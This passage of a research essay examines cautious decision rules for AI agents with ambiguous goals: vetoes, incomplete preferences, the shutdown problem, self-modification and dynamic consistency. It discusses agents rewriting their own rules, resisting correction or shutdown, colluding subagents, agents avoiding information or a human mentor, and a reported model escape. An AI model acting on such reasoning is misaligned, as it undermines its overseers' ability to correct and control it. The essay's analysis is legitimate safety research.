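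Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei proposes a law covering every leading developer, with an initial wait of 60 to 90 days when a model is much more capable. The two rules don't apply to exactly the same models, and Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment. Still, the difference suggests that a developer will accept much less delay alone than if its rivals had to wait too.

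These pauses are hard to reconcile with a simple race to the bottom, in which a company that fell behind would never stop voluntarily. But where the companies gave a length, the pauses were only weeks long. A maximin agent that does nothing would put its developer at a disadvantage for as long as it was on sale.

Altman and Brockman complain that they make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. They have started publishing OpenAI's progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a step towards a shared measure. In the race model, publishing capabilities usually makes things worse. In the two-company game, knowing that a rival is safe can keep both companies safe, but perplexity doesn't measure safety. So publishing it will probably help only if it leads to standards that companies can check each other against.

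### Can safeguards pay for themselves?

Amodei has long argued that companies can compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In his November essay, quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. When they gave this reason to the companies they had turned down, he says, those companies became much more interested in the practice. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect.

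This testimony comes from someone with an interest in the claim, and thezvi worries that candidates may cite a practice to show that they would fit in. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has sometimes given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead. If so, some of its safeguards did not pay for themselves, at least in the short run.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) formalizes the argument from trust. In its model, teams share a market in proportion to their speed, but customers may discover that a team has ignored safety and refuse its product. An unsafe team that works 1.5 times as fast as a safe rival takes 60% of the market if it isn't discovered, compared with 50% if it had stayed safe. Leaving aside the cost of precautions and any prize for winning, the team gains from being unsafe only if the chance of discovery is below one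 in six. The argument therefore depends on how easily outsiders can tell whether a developer is ignoring safety.

Preventing incidents can also save time. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing needed for its most capable training runs. If computing limits progress, a two-week pause delays training as much as ten weeks of monitoring does. The delay from monitoring therefore looks acceptable, although nobody can say how many incidents it will prevent.

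Regulation removes the advantage of dropping a safeguard by requiring every company to have it. Amodei now considers it the only way to ensure widespread compliance, and OpenAI wants shared standards so that careful companies are not at a disadvantage. An inspector can check whether a company monitors its training runs or waits 60 days. A rule for handling ambiguous goals would be harder to inspect, because its effect depends on which interpretations the developer includes. A company could keep the maximin rule in its forest agent but leave out soil stability, and still sell an agent that clears the dead wood.

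## Would an agent rewrite itself to remove its interpretations' vetoes?

An agent that follows the agreement restriction gives every interpretation a veto. Like Bewley's decision maker, it has incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. If the forest agent found clearing and doing nothing equally good, it would clear as soon as clearing scored slightly higher on tree count. Under the agreement restriction, it would still do nothing, because the soil interpretation would veto clearing.

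The committee picture is fairly general. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* starts from standard axioms for rational choice and drops the requirement that an agent can rank every pair of options. The remaining axioms describe an agent with a set of expected utilities instead of a single one.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, once defended such agents, arguing in *Why Subagents?* that a committee with vetoes has no utility function of its own, yet nobody can exploit it. His main example was a financial market, where any trader can refuse a trade. Four years later he had changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that such a committee would do better by its own standards if it gave up some of its vetoes, and so has a reason to rewrite itself. If they are right, a cautious rule could disappear even without pressure from competitors.

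### Two people and a pizza

Wentworth and David Lorell imagine having to choose one pizza between them. These are their scores:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David receive three offers, each to swap their current pizza for another, and accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. No utility function fits these choices. If "unranked" meant "equally good", mushroom would equal anchovy and anchovy would equal pepperoni, so mushroom would equal pepperoni, but both of them prefer pepperoni.

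Before the offers arrive, John and David can agree that John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy and David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. Giving up both vetoes outright could be unfair, for instance if pepperoni were offered mostly when they had anchovy. So Wentworth and Lorell randomize, once and at the start, whether each veto is given up, with probabilities that leave the chance of ending up with anchovy unchanged.

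To see the size of the effect, suppose they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings. The table gives the chance of ending up with each pizza.

| | Both keep their vetoes | Both give them up | John gives his up, David does with probability 7/9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 10.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Anchovy | 16.8% | 15.2% | 16.8% |
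| Pepperoni | 23.2% | 29.6% | 28.0% |
| Sausage | 48.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| David's average score | 3.024 | 3.056 | 3.072 |
| John's average score | 3.024 | 3.104 | 3.072 |

In the last column, 4.8 percentage points have moved from mushroom to pepperoni and nothing else has changed, so both of them gain.

The general argument uses three options, A, B and C, where the agent prefers B to A but doesn't rank C against either. Suppose it accepts C in place of A with some probability, and B in place of C with another. The frequency of C rises continuously with the first probability and falls continuously with the second. Some pair of probabilities, not both zero, therefore leaves that frequency unchanged, and the only effect is that A sometimes becomes B.

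If no such trio exists, a utility function can already represent the agent's preferences. We can group together options that the agent doesn't rank against each other. For any two groups, every option in one must then rank above every option in the other, because any exception would create a trio. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives the utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only a utility maximiser has no reason to change itself. If several trios exist, the committee members still have to bargain over which utility function to adopt.

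### What the argument takes for granted

Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch and list several weak points. David and John look ahead when they make the deal but not when they trade. That combination is odd in one agent, but it makes sense if a designer or a training process shapes the agent's preferences in advance.

If they also looked ahead while trading, they might sometimes accept a worse pizza to trade it later. When many vegetarians would give up a sausage pizza for a mushroom one, a mushroom pizza is worth more than its score. The deal would then have to use these trading values, which fall as time runs out and change with news about the vegetarians. A fixed ranking would go out of date, so they would have to agree on a policy instead.

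Two people may also expect different offers, and then there may be no probabilities that both find attractive. This matters less for the forest agent, because all its interpretations score outcomes predicted by the same world model. In the discussion below the post, Wentworth later mentioned another gap, which is that the agent has no reason to fill in its preferences about offers that have no chance of being made, because giving up a veto on them gains nothing.

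Markets may show how long such gains can go unclaimed. Most economists say that real markets don't behave like a single utility maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell reply that, if so, somebody could earn money by arranging the missing contracts. But arranging contracts among thousands of traders is hard, and an agent wouldn't have that difficulty with its own interpretations.

### Planning instead of rewriting

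The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks the fault lies in one short-sighted way of using vetoes, and that incomplete preferences don't require it. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he had already criticized a related family of arguments that rely on money pumps. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than when it started. Thornley points out that these arguments are not theorems, and he thinks the case for complete preferences needs an assumption that is probably false. Gustafsson, however, finds the money-pump argument for completeness compelling in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

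In his reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley suggests another rule, which he calls Caprice. The agent compares whole sequences of trades and rejects a sequence if another available one scores at least as high on every utility function and higher on at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the rest. Suppose the committee has mushroom and knows it can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. Caprice rules out keeping mushroom, because the two-step plan ends with pepperoni. The committee makes the first trade without any deal about vetoes, and it still doesn't rank anchovy against pepperoni.

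An agent that doesn't see the second offer coming would keep its mushroom, but it would never learn that it had missed the pepperoni, so the loss wouldn't prompt it to change. Thornley concludes that an agent either sees the loss and avoids it by planning, or doesn't see it and has no reason to change its preferences. He accepts that a far-sighted designer, or a training process, might still complete a short-sighted agent's preferences.

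Wentworth answered that real agents rarely know which offers will come. Thornley replied that the agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. If it takes the anchovy and then has a probability r of being offered pepperoni and accepting it, John's average score is 1 + 2r and David's is 3 − r. Mushroom gives John 2 and David 1. When r is above a half, both do better with the anchovy, so the agent trades. When r is below a half, John does better with mushroom and David with the anchovy, so the agent may do either without making a mistake by the committee's standards.

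Unlike the agreement restriction, Caprice does not protect against losses relative to the status quo. It forbids only plans that are worse all round than some alternative, so after the first trade the agent may stop at anchovy, which leaves John with 1 point instead of the 2 he started with. In the forest with single actions, it would let the agent plant trees at a loss of 8 points on native species, because no other single action is better than planting on all three interpretations.

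A stricter version would use both tests, first keeping only the plans that no interpretation scores below the default, then dropping any plan that another remaining plan beats. If the agent starts with mushroom, the only outcomes that pass the first test are keeping mushroom and ending with pepperoni, and the second test drops mushroom. This avoids the waste and protects John. But the agent has to carry out the rest of the plan once it has the anchovy, even though David would veto the next step if his veto still applied.

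### Does the agent's behaviour become complete anyway?

Sami Petersen turned replies of this kind into theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent may pick any currently acceptable plan unless it strictly preferred another currently acceptable plan at an earlier point.

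Now suppose the trades run in the other direction, so the committee has pepperoni and can swap it for anchovy, then anchovy for mushroom. An agent willing to make any swap between unranked options could make both swaps and end up with mushroom, which is worse than pepperoni. Petersen's rule lets the agent swap pepperoni for anchovy but not anchovy for mushroom, because pepperoni was available earlier and is better than mushroom.

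Petersen proves that an agent with this rule is invulnerable, provided its preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. The result also holds under uncertainty. If the agent picks its favourite plan again at every step, Petersen has to assume that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. He doesn't need this assumption for an agent that predicts its own later choices and reasons backwards from them.

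A rule that looks back at earlier options could restrict the agent more and more, until it behaved as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling, and argues that it doesn't happen if the agent knows the choices ahead or has probabilities for them. In his example, a hungry and thirsty mule can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the water, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it chose that direction arbitrarily, which is what we wanted.

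Unexpected choices are harder to handle. Suppose the committee turns down pepperoni for anchovy, expecting no further choices, and is then offered mushroom. It must keep the anchovy, even though it doesn't rank anchovy against mushroom. Petersen shows that this doesn't happen if the tree of choices grows without adding new outcomes. He also proves a limit on how much new outcomes can restrict the agent. If the options fall into separate classes, with everything ranked within a class and nothing ranked between classes, the agent can always choose among at least as many options as there are classes.

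A committee with vetoes generally fails this condition. Every member ranks sausage above both mushroom and anchovy, so the condition would put all three in one class, but the committee doesn't rank mushroom against anchovy. The forest agent has the same problem if burning the woodland is the worst action on every interpretation, since burning can then be ranked against both clearing and planting, which can't be ranked against each other. Another of Petersen's results still applies. It requires only that the agent's preferences are transitive, and it keeps the choice open between unranked options that nothing else strictly beats.

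In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that Petersen had moved the trammelling to the start, when the agent picks one of several plans and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that match the plan. Petersen replied that the set of acceptable plans never shrank, and that an agent facing the same choice again might pick differently. He also showed how a utility function would mispredict such an agent's choices. Suppose we see the committee sometimes choose pepperoni and sometimes anchovy, and conclude that it values them equally. We would then expect it to choose a slightly better anchovy pizza over the pepperoni every time, but it might still take the pepperoni.

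Another commenter raised a case in which the agent can take mushroom now, or take anchovy and later swap it for pepperoni. An agent that sees both steps must reliably choose anchovy over mushroom, although it doesn't rank the two. Petersen answered that it can still end up with either anchovy or pepperoni. Both descriptions are correct, because he counts the outcomes that remain open and his critics look at the steps along the way. When an agent plans ahead like this, a designer can still use a veto to limit how badly things turn out, but the veto may not keep the agent from ever taking a particular step.

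### Agents designed to have gaps

The dispute matters because Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to solve the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes Thornley's proof that, under six assumptions, an agent will interfere with the button whenever it has a preference between what happens if the button is pressed and what happens if it isn't. Thornley therefore wants an agent with no preference between futures of different lengths, and with ordinary preferences between futures of the same length.

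We can think of such an agent as a committee with one member who wants the button pressed and another who doesn't. Wentworth worried that the two would trade. The agent would then press the button when the first member had a lot to gain and prevent it from being pressed when the second did, which is what the gap was meant to rule out. Petersen said his results don't depend on building an agent out of subagents, but he agreed that such collusion looked like the major initial hurdle to building one that way.

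Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to have such a gap. According to Thorstad, their agents move around small grids, collect coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. A score called Neutrality is highest when every possible game length is equally likely. A second score, Usefulness, compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of the same length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both scores.

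Thorstad objects that the Usefulness score misses a loss. Suppose a short game allows one coin and a long one allows two. An agent that always presses the button to lengthen the game collects two coins and a perfectly neutral agent averages 1.5, yet both have a Usefulness of 1. If the long game allowed 100 coins, the averages would be 100 and 50.5, and the gap keeps growing without limit as the long game offers more coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that Usefulness differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Their experiments also don't show whether a more capable agent would close the gap by itself, because these agents can only move around a grid and cannot rewrite themselves.

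Thornley has acknowledged a related difficulty. An agent usually has a reason to protect its preferences, because if they changed, it would make choices that are worse by its current standards. It has no such reason to keep a gap between two unranked options, because if it came to prefer one of them, it would choose something it was already willing to choose. It has no reason to close the gap either. Thornley considered training agents to value keeping their current preferences, though he wouldn't want to rely on that.

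*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown differently, using a robot that tries to satisfy a person's preferences and learns about them from her choices. Every act includes an instruction to shut down or keep running. The model requires her preferences among outcomes to be independent of her preferences about shutdown.

### Which vetoes the forest agent would give up

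The forest agent does nothing if it can choose only single actions. It would gain by permitting a lottery that clears with probability 0.625 and plants otherwise, since that lottery beats doing nothing on every interpretation. Wentworth and Lorell's condition applies once we count the lottery as an option, because the agent ranks the lottery above doing nothing and doesn't rank clearing relative to either of them.

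Permission to hold the lottery isn't enough, because the old vetoes would block either action after the draw. The agent also has to remove the soil interpretation's veto on clearing and the native-species interpretation's veto on planting, and accept a 37.5% chance of planting. Removing the vetoes eliminates only waste if the designer wanted every interpretation to do at least as well as the default on average, but it also eliminates intended caution if she wanted the agent never to risk the native species.

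The agent's incentive to drop vetoes is also limited, because it would only make a change that doesn't lower the score on any interpretation. This incentive therefore gives it no reason to clear the wood for certain, which would lose a point on soil. Rewriting itself raises its expected score from 0 to at most 4.66, compared with 5.54 for clearing. If planting weren't available, no deal would help, and the agent would stay paralysed with no reason to rewrite itself. The same is true of an agent torn between a goal and its exact opposite.

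When the agent considers more decisions at once, it can find more combinations of actions that pass every veto. Suppose it could also dig drainage ditches, which score −1 on tree count, −1 on native species and 3 on soil. Its vetoes block ditches and clearing separately, but together they score 5, 4 and 2, so the agent would do both without needing a lottery. Its expected score would be 4.58. But the ditches lower that score by 0.96, and the agent digs them only to offset clearing's negative score on soil, an interpretation that it considers 99% likely to be wrong.

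A complete rewrite would be riskier than any of these deals. Suppose the agent replaced its vetoes with a single utility function, a weighted average of the three interpretations. To be willing to mix clearing and planting, it must score them equally, which requires a weight on native species of between 3/16 and 4/17 (about 0.19 to 0.24). Its credence in native species is 0.39, so the weights that fit the deal are not the ones its evidence supports. They also leave a lot open:

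| Weight on tree count | Weight on native species | Weight on soil | Score for clearing | Score for planting | Score for spraying concrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 12.5 |
| 0.76 | 0.24 | 0 | 5.76 | 5.76 | −20 |

Both utility functions allow the lottery. If somebody later offered to spray the slopes with concrete, which scores −20, −20 and 20 under the three interpretations, an agent with the first function would accept and ruin the woodland. An agent with the second would refuse, as would one that still had its vetoes. The gain that Wentworth and Lorell describe comes from choices the agent can foresee, so the agent could get it by waiving vetoes only for a plan it has worked out in full. The concrete would be a new option, so any of the three interpretations could still veto it.

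## Does an agent that plans for the worst case keep its own rule over time?

A committee of interpretations may agree to waive its vetoes because every member gains, but an older argument about self-improving machines suggests that an agent will defend its goals. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that such machines will come to represent their goals as utility functions and protect those functions from change. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists having checkers added to its goal, because it would then play less chess. In rare cases an agent would accept a change to its goals. A very poor system might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would rather keep part of its goals than be destroyed.

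### Three kinds of agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems. In their model, every action has two parts. The agent does something in the world, and it also picks the policy or the utility function that it will have at the next step. They compare three ways of scoring a plan:

| Agent | Which utility function scores the future | Who it assumes will make later choices | What it does |
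|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Makes no difference to the result | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present policy | Is indifferent, so may rewrite itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present one | The policy it will have by then | Makes only harmless changes |

Suppose a chess program finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score of 1. A hedonistic agent uses the bug, because it would then score every future 1. An ignorant agent doesn't take into account that its altered successor will play differently, so both options look equally good to it. A realistic agent foresees that the successor would stop trying to win, judges that future by its current goal, and doesn't use the bug.

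Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only adopt policies that act optimally by its original utility function. The result covers only the situations the agent reaches, so a new policy might still behave badly in others. An earlier theorem by Hibbard showed only that some optimal policy leaves itself unchanged, which is true of ignorant agents too. The realistic agent needs no penalty for rewriting itself, so it can still make useful changes, such as speeding up its code.

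The proof relies on averaging. If a successor would act badly after some observation, its expected score falls by the loss times the probability of that observation, so the agent rejects that successor. But a loss in one future doesn't affect a worst-case score if another future is worse. All three agents in the model maximise expected utility, so the theorem shows that a realistic agent protects what it wants, but leaves open whether an agent that follows maximin would keep following that rule.

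### Ellsberg's urn

An agent is dynamically consistent if it later carries out the plan it judged best at the start. Agents that maximise expected utility and update by Bayes' rule have this property. Maximin agents can lack it, and the usual example is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each bet names one or more colours and pays 1 if the ball is one of them. The agent values each bet at its lowest chance of winning across all possible mixtures.

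| Bet | Lowest chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

The agent would rather bet on red than on black, but it would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". People typically choose the same way. No single set of probabilities for the colours fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires black to be more likely than red.

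Now suppose that yellow pays 1 whatever the agent does, and that the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow before it chooses between red and black. The best plan is to choose black, which guarantees an expected payoff of 2/3. Then the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, and it updates each mixture separately. If the urn has k black balls, the chance of red is now 30/(30 + k), which runs from 1/3 to 1, and the chance of black runs from 0 to 2/3. The lowest chance is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent abandons its plan and picks red.

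An agent that will do this effectively holds a bet on red or yellow from the start, with a guaranteed 1/3 chance of winning. It would therefore give up any amount less than a third of the prize to commit to black beforehand. The plan to bet on black was safe because fewer black balls meant more yellow ones. Once the agent knows the ball isn't yellow, the extra yellow balls no longer make up for a shortage of black ones.

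The forest agent's lottery, which guarantees 0.125 before the draw, has the same problem, because the agent would refuse either action afterwards.

Plain maximin over interpretations, with single actions and no lotteries, does not have this problem when the agent learns only that some interpretations are wrong. A plan's worst score overall is then the lowest of its worst scores after each possible answer, so choosing the best worst case after each answer also gives the best worst case overall. The problem arises when the agent knows some probabilities but not others.

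For example, suppose the agent trusts its credence of 1/3 in tree count but has no idea how to divide the rest between native species and soil. One action scores 1 if the goal is tree count or soil, another scores 1 if it is native species or soil, and both score 0 otherwise. These are the bets on red or yellow and on black or yellow. If the forester will say only whether she meant soil, the agent expects to switch actions on hearing "no", which lowers its guaranteed expected score from 2/3 to 1/3, so it would rather not ask. A full answer would raise the guarantee to 1. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid only partial answers, but people probably give mostly partial answers.

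### What it takes to keep a plan

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, remove the inconsistency by restricting the agent's set of probabilities. Given their other axioms, a maximin agent is dynamically consistent if and only if it updates each probability separately and its set is "rectangular". A set is rectangular if it contains every combination of a probability for the next piece of news and a probability for what follows that news, even when the two come from different members of the set.

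In the urn example, the agent would have to combine the assumption that there are no yellow balls, which is true if 60 are black, with the assumption that every ball that isn't yellow is red, which is true if none are black. Together these describe an urn of 90 red balls, though the agent knows there are only 30. The guaranteed chance of winning with black or yellow drops to 0, so the agent plans to choose red from the start and keeps to that plan. But a bet on red alone now has a guaranteed chance of only 1/9, although a third of the balls are red.

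With the same remedy, the forest agent does nothing. A rectangular set lets the imagined opponent choose the interpretation after the draw, so the lottery's worst-case value is 0.625 × (−1) + 0.375 × (−8) = −3.625.

Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in Ellsberg's urn. They recommend their model for settings where beliefs naturally concern the next step, as in much of macroeconomics and finance. Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which news arrives. If the agent first learned whether the ball was red, its original set would already be rectangular. A designer would therefore have to know in advance what the agent will learn and when.

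Switching to a milder rule doesn't avoid this. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, find that the smooth rule needs a condition similar to rectangularity. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, study agents that compute the value of each step from the value of the next. Under the usual assumptions, such an agent must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion, which roughly means it can't become less cautious when all its prospects improve by the same amount.

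Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, keep the agent to its original plan by changing how it updates. After the news, the agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of its probabilities, selected so that its original choice is still best. In the urn, it can drop every mixture with fewer than 30 black balls. Black then has a lowest chance of 1/2 and red 1/3, so it stays with black. If yellow had paid nothing, the best plan would have been red, and after the same news the agent would instead drop the mixtures with more than 30 black balls and stay with red. Even an option the agent never chooses can affect which probabilities it has to keep.

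The agent also has to give up backward induction, the standard method of solving a problem from its last step backward and treating each later choice as a separate problem. Hanany and Klibanoff show that no rule compatible with backward induction allows both of Ellsberg's choices in this setting.

In the forest, Hanany and Klibanoff's method lets the agent act after the draw. If the draw comes up "clear", the agent can keep all the weightings of the interpretations under which clearing scores at least 0.125. These include full weight on native species, so it would still refuse to spray concrete. But the agent would also stick to its plan if it kept only the weighting of 0.1875 on native species and 0.8125 on soil, under which concrete scores 12.5. Hanany and Klibanoff identify the version of their method that keeps as many weightings as possible, which is safer here.

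An agent can also keep its rule and plan around its own later choices. In *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, Siniscalchi (2011) analyses this approach, called consistent planning. In his version of the urn, the agent can take a safe option at the start that guarantees 1/2, because it pays 1/2 if the ball is red or black and 1 if it is yellow. The agent would prefer to plan on black, which guarantees 2/3, but it predicts that it would later switch to red, which guarantees only 1/3. It therefore takes the safe option, which avoids half of the loss in guaranteed value that switching would have caused.

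A consistent planner may turn down free information, as the forest agent did with the partial answer. Siniscalchi considers this less paradoxical than it looks, because refusing also limits what the agent can do later, which the agent prefers.

### Counting what would have happened

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of worst-case planning for agents whose models are too simple to contain the exact truth. Under its updating rule, the agent keeps track of what it stood to gain in events that did not happen.

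When the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, it doesn't rescale the chances of red and black. For each mixture, it keeps the original chances and adds a fixed amount, which is the chance of yellow times the prize yellow would have paid. With k black balls, the two choices are worth

black: k/90 + (60 − k)/90 = 2/3

red: 30/90 + (60 − k)/90 = 1 − k/90.

Black is worth 2/3 for every mixture and red is worth 1/3 at worst, so the agent carries out its plan. It doesn't need to discard any mixtures or invent impossible ones. But its choice depends on a prize it already knows it hasn't won, and it has to know how much that prize would have been.

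Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, show that agents can learn when their models give only a range of probabilities. In one example, a household robot can predict how objects move but can describe people's behaviour only as a set of possibilities. In each round, the environment may pick the worst possibility in the set, and it may react to what the robot did earlier. They measure regret against the most that any policy could guarantee under the true model. For repeated tasks with a finite number of states, their bound on total regret grows with the square root of the number of attempts, T, whereas an earlier bound grew with T^(2/3). With 10,000 times as many attempts, the new bound on regret per attempt falls by a factor of 100 and the old one by a factor of about 22. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

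An agent with low regret in this sense also takes advantage of friendlier environments. Its average reward is close to or above the highest guarantee from any of its models that fit the environment.

These bounds assume a known reward function, so they don't cover ambiguous goals. The benchmark would also be easy to meet for such goals. If the forest agent can choose only single actions and never finds out which interpretation is right, the most it can guarantee is 0, so an agent that did nothing forever would have no regret.

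### Is it rational to behave like this?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* that these difficulties discredit the whole approach. They say that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd.

Their main example concerns sunk costs. Suppose the agent can pay a fee at the start to make yellow pay out too. It then learns that the ball isn't yellow, so the fee no longer affects what it can win. But an agent that keeps its plans will bet on black if it paid the fee and on red if it didn't. They also object to agents that avoid information, and to beliefs that change with the agent's tastes and not only with the facts. Hanany and Klibanoff's agent has beliefs of this kind, since what it wanted beforehand determines which mixtures it drops.

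Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's choices as a habit that serves people well elsewhere, because somebody who offers you a bet may have rigged the odds. If this is right, it counts against maximin for an ambiguous goal, because the forester didn't choose what she meant in order to defeat the agent. They do not discuss minimax regret or Bewley's incomplete preferences, so their criticism isn't aimed at the agreement restriction.

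Hanany and Klibanoff had already embraced dependence on past choices as the way to achieve consistency. Hill (2020) argues that standard treatments formalise dynamic consistency wrongly and that a better version removes the conflict. Other defenders replied that people may find ambiguity-sensitive behaviour appealing even as a standard for how they ought to act. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein grant that the Bayesian method doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them.

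That concession matters for the forest agent, whose credences may rest on little evidence. An agent that maximises expected score is consistent over time even if its credences are wrong. In the urn, the sunk-cost behaviour seems a small oddity to accept in exchange for a guarantee of 2/3 instead of 1/3, though an agent facing long chains of decisions would have to keep track of many prizes it never won.

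### What the agent would turn into

Omohundro expects self-improving systems to behave more and more like rational economic agents, which suggests that a maximin agent would end up maximising expected value. No published result seems to settle this, but we can borrow the test that a realistic agent applies and score each possible successor by the maximin agent's present standard, the value it can guarantee at the start. In the table, the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow before it chooses.

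| Successor | Guarantee if yellow pays 1 | Guarantee if yellow pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin, updating each mixture separately | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Maximin, keeping its original plan | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Expected value, believing black likelier than red | 2/3 | 0 |
| Expected value, believing red likelier than black | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The successor that keeps to the plan does at least as well as every other successor in both columns. By its own standard, the agent therefore has a reason to become consistent over time while staying cautious. In the forest example, that standard also rules out becoming an agent that maximises expected score with its present credences, because that successor would certainly clear the wood.

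An expected-value maximiser can match the plan-keeper on any one decision, because by the minimax theorem some weighting makes the maximin choice best or tied for best. But that weighting depends on the available options rather than on evidence, so it would have to change with each new decision.

Whether the agent would rewrite its rule also depends on when it gets the chance. Before the draw, the maximin agent wants to bind itself to black. Once it learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates each mixture, binding itself to black would lower its guarantee from 1/3 to 0, so it would refuse. An agent that gains the ability to rewrite itself halfway through a plan may therefore keep the inconsistent rule, at least for that plan. A designer who wants the agent to keep its plans would do better to build that in from the start.

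Designers don't always want an agent to keep its rule. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent that starts with the wrong utility function will resist correction. It may also modify itself to stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short term and the methods that enforce it come from outside the agent.

Calls to a mentor could be vulnerable in the same way. In the earlier example with Cohen and Hutter's agent, doing nothing had a worst-case reward of 0.50, compared with 0.45 for handing over to a forester who was sure to clear. Judged by the worst case alone, the agent would do better if it rewrote itself never to call her. Their agent has some protection, because rewriting itself would be an unprecedented event, and it has no reason to cause one.

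### Can the agent learn its way out?

If the agent eventually learns what the forester meant, it will no longer matter whether it keeps its cautious rule. The Lavaland-style robot in Liampas's experiments reached that point after a few dozen answers at most. But an agent might fail to learn this for several reasons.

The agent might prevent its own learning. According to Everitt and colleagues, if a realistic agent learns by changing its utility function as evidence comes in, it will have an incentive to stop learning, because it judges the future by the function it has now. The designer can avoid this by giving the agent the fixed goal of doing what the forester meant, so that learning changes only its beliefs about her.

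Under plain maximin, an interpretation also keeps its veto when evidence makes it unlikely without ruling it out. Trimming by credence would help. With β = 0.995, the agent would drop soil from its list after a single note that the forester would have been ten times less likely to write if she had meant soil.

New information can also increase uncertainty. The agent in the urn example knew that the chance of red was exactly 1/3. After it learned that the ball wasn't yellow, the chance could be anything from 1/3 to 1.

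Finally, more observations may not remove the ambiguity. Epstein and Schneider show that an agent's set of probabilities need not shrink to a single one, even over an unlimited horizon. If someone keeps drawing from the same urn and putting the ball back, the agent will learn how many balls are black. If every draw comes from a new urn with an unrelated mixture, the agent learns nothing about the current urn from earlier draws. The forester's answers are like draws from the same urn as long as the agent keeps its world model. A new model may split "native species" into those present before the woodland was planted and those that arrived later, and she may never have said which she meant.
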